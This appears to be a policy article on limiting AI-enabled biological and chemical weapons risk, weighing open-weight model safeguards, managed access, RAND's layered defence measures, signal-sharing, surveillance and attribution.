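An open-weight developer has to take its precautions before publication, and can start by testing the model. In April 2026 SecureBio had a week to examine two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters switched off. The model beat every human expert score on written tests, and did well on longer computer-based tasks, though those results were less conclusive. GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could still add safeguards afterwards. Testers of an open-weight model have to assume that users will remove the safeguards and train the model further, so they must try both themselves. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and concluded that even a version with extra training in biology was weaker than its existing closed model o3.

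A developer can also leave hazardous data out of training, as Evo 2's developers did with the genomes of many viruses. The aim is to keep dangerous information out of the model, rather than train the model to withhold it. In 2025 researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that language models trained on filtered data withstood far more later tampering than models with ordinary safeguards, without losing unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so exclusion works best when that information is hard to find elsewhere.

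For that reason, some scientists want to control the data itself. Guerra suggests tiers of access that would let only legitimate scientists see the datasets most useful for misuse, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Data that is already public, like a published model, cannot be recalled, so such limits would help most with data that laboratories have not yet produced.

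Managed access means letting verified people use a model or dataset while keeping it from everyone else. Geneticists already share human genome data this way to protect privacy. Axios reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and other research biology capabilities from general users of its most capable model. Some companies let customers use design tools through a website without obtaining the model's parameters.

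The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) is sceptical of managed access to these tools, arguing that nobody has defined which tools need it, who should run it or who should qualify. It adds that the cost would be prohibitive for the university groups that make many of the tools, and that other scientists would find it harder to build on their work. A shared platform paid for by a research funder would address much of the cost objection, but it would not settle who qualifies, and a foreign scientist might reasonably fear exclusion. NTI is also concerned that limited access leaves outsiders knowing less about what the models can do, which makes the models harder to govern.

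Finally, a developer can release a model in stages, offering it online first and publishing the parameters later if the early months reveal no serious misuse. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety in this way. But they note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If a developer waits six months, a less careful rival may publish something similar first.

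### The case for publishing anyway

Scientists can examine how an open-weight model works, adapt it to their own field and repeat one another's results. A hospital or public health laboratory can run one on confidential patient records without sending them to a foreign company. Defenders can also use these models, for example to look for unusual patterns in clinic reports or compare candidate vaccines.

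Poorer countries have a further reason to value openness, because a downloaded model keeps working, while a closed model's owner can raise the price, withdraw from a country or comply with another government's sanctions. The code-sharing website GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, and reported a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Özcan and colleagues also cite an estimate that open science in general adds €65–95 billion a year to the EU's economy, though they acknowledge little direct evidence on open-weight models.

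These benefits are a strong argument against a general ban but a weaker one against withholding a few dangerous abilities, because most users never need help with virology. Some do, including vaccine researchers, and a badly run access scheme would harm them most. Guerra accepts that controls will work only if they keep AI useful for beneficial research.

### RAND's nine measures

RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026; summarised by Homeland Security News Wire under the same title) proposes defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. It assesses what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a usable weapon, then examines where safeguards could make those steps harder. Guerra, one of its authors, explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI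 Era* (2026) that the strategy concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, so it may give less weight to measures against smaller attacks.

The report concludes that several of its nine measures become less effective if the United States acts alone. The last column of the table applies that conclusion to each group of measures by describing what an attacker could do abroad.

| Measures | Can they work without the holdout's consent? | If the United States acts alone |
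|---|---|---|
| Three that limit access to information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access | No, the developer has to adopt them | Users can switch to a foreign model |
| One that expands checks on biological products and customers | Yes if the holdout is an AI developer, no if it is the supplier | Buyers can order from a foreign supplier |
| Two that detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models and by sharing warnings | Monitoring cannot, but everyone else can still share warnings | Foreign services and private computers stay out of sight |
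| Three that deter attacks, through early warning, attribution and rapid response | Mostly | They still protect Americans, but warnings may come later and evidence abroad may be out of reach |

If an AI developer refuses to take part, most of the remaining protection is physical. The developer's model may give an attacker good advice, but it cannot supply DNA, prevent a hospital from recognising an outbreak or stop anyone from making a vaccine.

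If an attacker had to pass four independent barriers and each stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 would succeed. An open-weight model that removed one barrier would double that to one in eight, but the other three would still stop most attempts. Real barriers are less independent, since someone skilled enough to pass one is more likely to pass the next, and a good enough model might weaken several at once.

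### Combining weak signals

A would-be attacker may question several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from different shops. Each business sees only an ambiguous request, but the requests together may form a worrying pattern. RAND therefore wants companies and governments to share warning signs through a central system.

Sharing could also reduce false alarms. In an invented example, a million people use AI models, order DNA and buy laboratory equipment, and one of them is planning an attack. Each of the three kinds of business flags 80% of dangerous customers and 1% of innocent ones.

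| Kinds of business that must all flag a customer | Innocent people flagged | Chance of flagging the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One | About 10,000 | 80% |
| Two | About 100 | 64% |
| Three | About 1 | 51% |

Investigators could question 100 people but not 10,000. However, the example assumes that the businesses make their mistakes independently. A virologist working on a new vaccine might look suspicious to all three for the same reason, so real systems would flag more innocent scientists than the table shows. If the attacker used an open-weight model on a private computer, the AI company would have no signal to report, and investigators would have to rely on the other two businesses.

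Records of how someone designed a sequence might fill part of that gap. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that design tools produce a tamper-evident log, which a customer could submit with a DNA order. If a developer refused to take part, its tool would produce no log, and a supplier could treat the absence as a reason to ask more questions. The tool's users would then have a reason to want logs even if the developer did not want them.

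It would also burden honest scientists who use older or simpler tools. Berke and colleagues consider the technology mature. They think the main obstacles are that nobody has the job of running the shared system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and institutions have few people to review the records. They recommend designing the governance before spending more on the technology. They also recommend a voluntary trial among DNA suppliers.

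### Finding and stopping an outbreak

Disease surveillance doesn't require an agreement with whoever made the pathogen. Since 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a programme that tests samples from volunteers arriving on international flights. It found the first known North American case of one Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. The programme can work even if a traveller's home government doesn't cooperate or know that an outbreak has begun.

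The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American officials, met on AI in June 2026 and then called for AI-enabled surveillance, diagnostics, drug and vaccine development, and forensics. According to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the commission also wants model safeguards and DNA screening that adapts to new threats. The four AI-enabled measures would still help if a foreign developer ignored the safeguards.

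Disease monitoring and vaccines have limits. A contagious disease may spread for weeks before anyone notices, and a vaccine arrives after some people have died. Routine tests look for known diseases, so they can miss an engineered one. Broader tests, which read all the genetic material in a sample, can find unfamiliar pathogens but cost more and produce more false alarms. If a government closed airports after every unexplained signal, people would soon stop trusting the system. Governments can respond more cheaply at first by taking more samples and warning hospitals, and save disruptive measures for confirmed cases.

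### Lone attackers, funded groups and states

RAND concludes that restrictions on information and materials may stop an individual with little money or training, but that a state can often get around them. The chance of being caught may also deter an individual who fears prison, but not one who expects to die in the attack.

Transformer notes that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine each year. AI could change this by giving relevant skills to violent people who would never have trained as scientists. Insiders are a different problem. Checks on suppliers would not have stopped the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, because he worked with anthrax.

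A funded group can hire scientists, set up companies and keep trying after a refusal. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attack failed. It then turned to sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The cult failed with biological weapons because they were too difficult for it, which supports keeping the physical barriers high. The case also shows that a group blocked from one kind of weapon may switch to another. A funded group needs suppliers, premises and members, so investigators have more to find than they would with an individual.

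A state can train its own experts and build its own laboratories, so withholding an AI model may only slow it down. In 2024, CNAS, a think tank in Washington, considered states unlikely to launch large biological attacks soon because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. Others can also threaten a state's leaders, territory and trade if they can identify it as the attacker.

Attribution and medical preparation make each other more effective. If a government expects to gain 10 units from an attack and lose 40 if it is punished, attacking is a bad choice when the government sees more than a 25% chance of being identified and punished. If good vaccines and fast treatment reduce the gain to 2, any chance above 5% is enough to make attacking a bad choice.

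But biological attribution is slow. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax case, and a later review by the US National Academies found that the science alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. A state can also obstruct an investigation. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and the World Health Organization has said that China did not provide all the data it requested. Attribution can begin without a holdout's consent, but it may not reach a firm answer, which is dangerous when the answer might justify retaliation.

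### The chemical equivalents

Many toxic chemicals harm people within minutes or hours and do not spread from person to person as an infection does, so emergency crews need detectors, protective clothing and antidotes nearby. The US government keeps nerve-agent antidotes at more than 1,300 sites, within an hour of over 90% of the population. These antidotes work whether or not anyone used AI to make the chemical, but they offer less protection against a new chemical that harms the body in an unfamiliar way.

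Chemical attacks can be identified faster than biological ones. Eight days after the Novichok attack in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain announced the type of nerve agent and accused Russia, which denied involvement. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. This fast attribution and public punishment did not stop such poisons from being used again. In 2020, Alexei Navalny was poisoned with an agent from the same family, and European governments again blamed Russia.

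Forensic chemists can sometimes trace an agent without the suspected state's consent. After the 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in Syria, international investigators used the sarin's chemical make-up to link it to the Syrian government's original stockpile. They had samples from that stockpile because Syria had joined the CWC. Investigators might have no samples to compare with a chemical that AI had helped to design.

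Planning for AI in chemical defence is at an earlier stage. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out a research agenda that includes crisis management and deterrence, and calls for more cooperation between sectors. Hospitals and fire services can practise for a chemical accident before that research is done, and responding to an accident takes much of the same equipment as responding to an attack.

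### Who pays, and how soon would it work?

RAND admits that some of its measures will take years to build and test, while open-weight models trail closed ones by months. If a government waits for proof of danger, the capability could be public before its defences are ready. But acting early may mean spending a lot on a threat that never materialises, when the health ministry also needs money to treat patients now.

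Protective measures are easiest to justify when they also have other uses. Disease surveillance and faster vaccine production help against natural epidemics, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that some safeguards address both deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents. Monitoring AI conversations is harder to justify this way because it does little against natural disease.

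Somebody also has to turn each proposal into a programme with staff, a budget and a measure of success. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, published by RAND, describes how RAND and the organisation Helena brought 15 experts together in May 2026 to work on this. The participants looked at what each measure would need from others, which trade-offs it involved and where coordination might fail.

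Spending only at home would leave gaps, because an outbreak may begin in a country with few laboratories, and neighbouring states may learn of it only when travellers fall ill. Richer governments can pay for testing and training in such countries without the agreement of any AI developer. The host government must agree, but this is an easier request than asking it to restrict AI, because it gets better protection against diseases its people already have.
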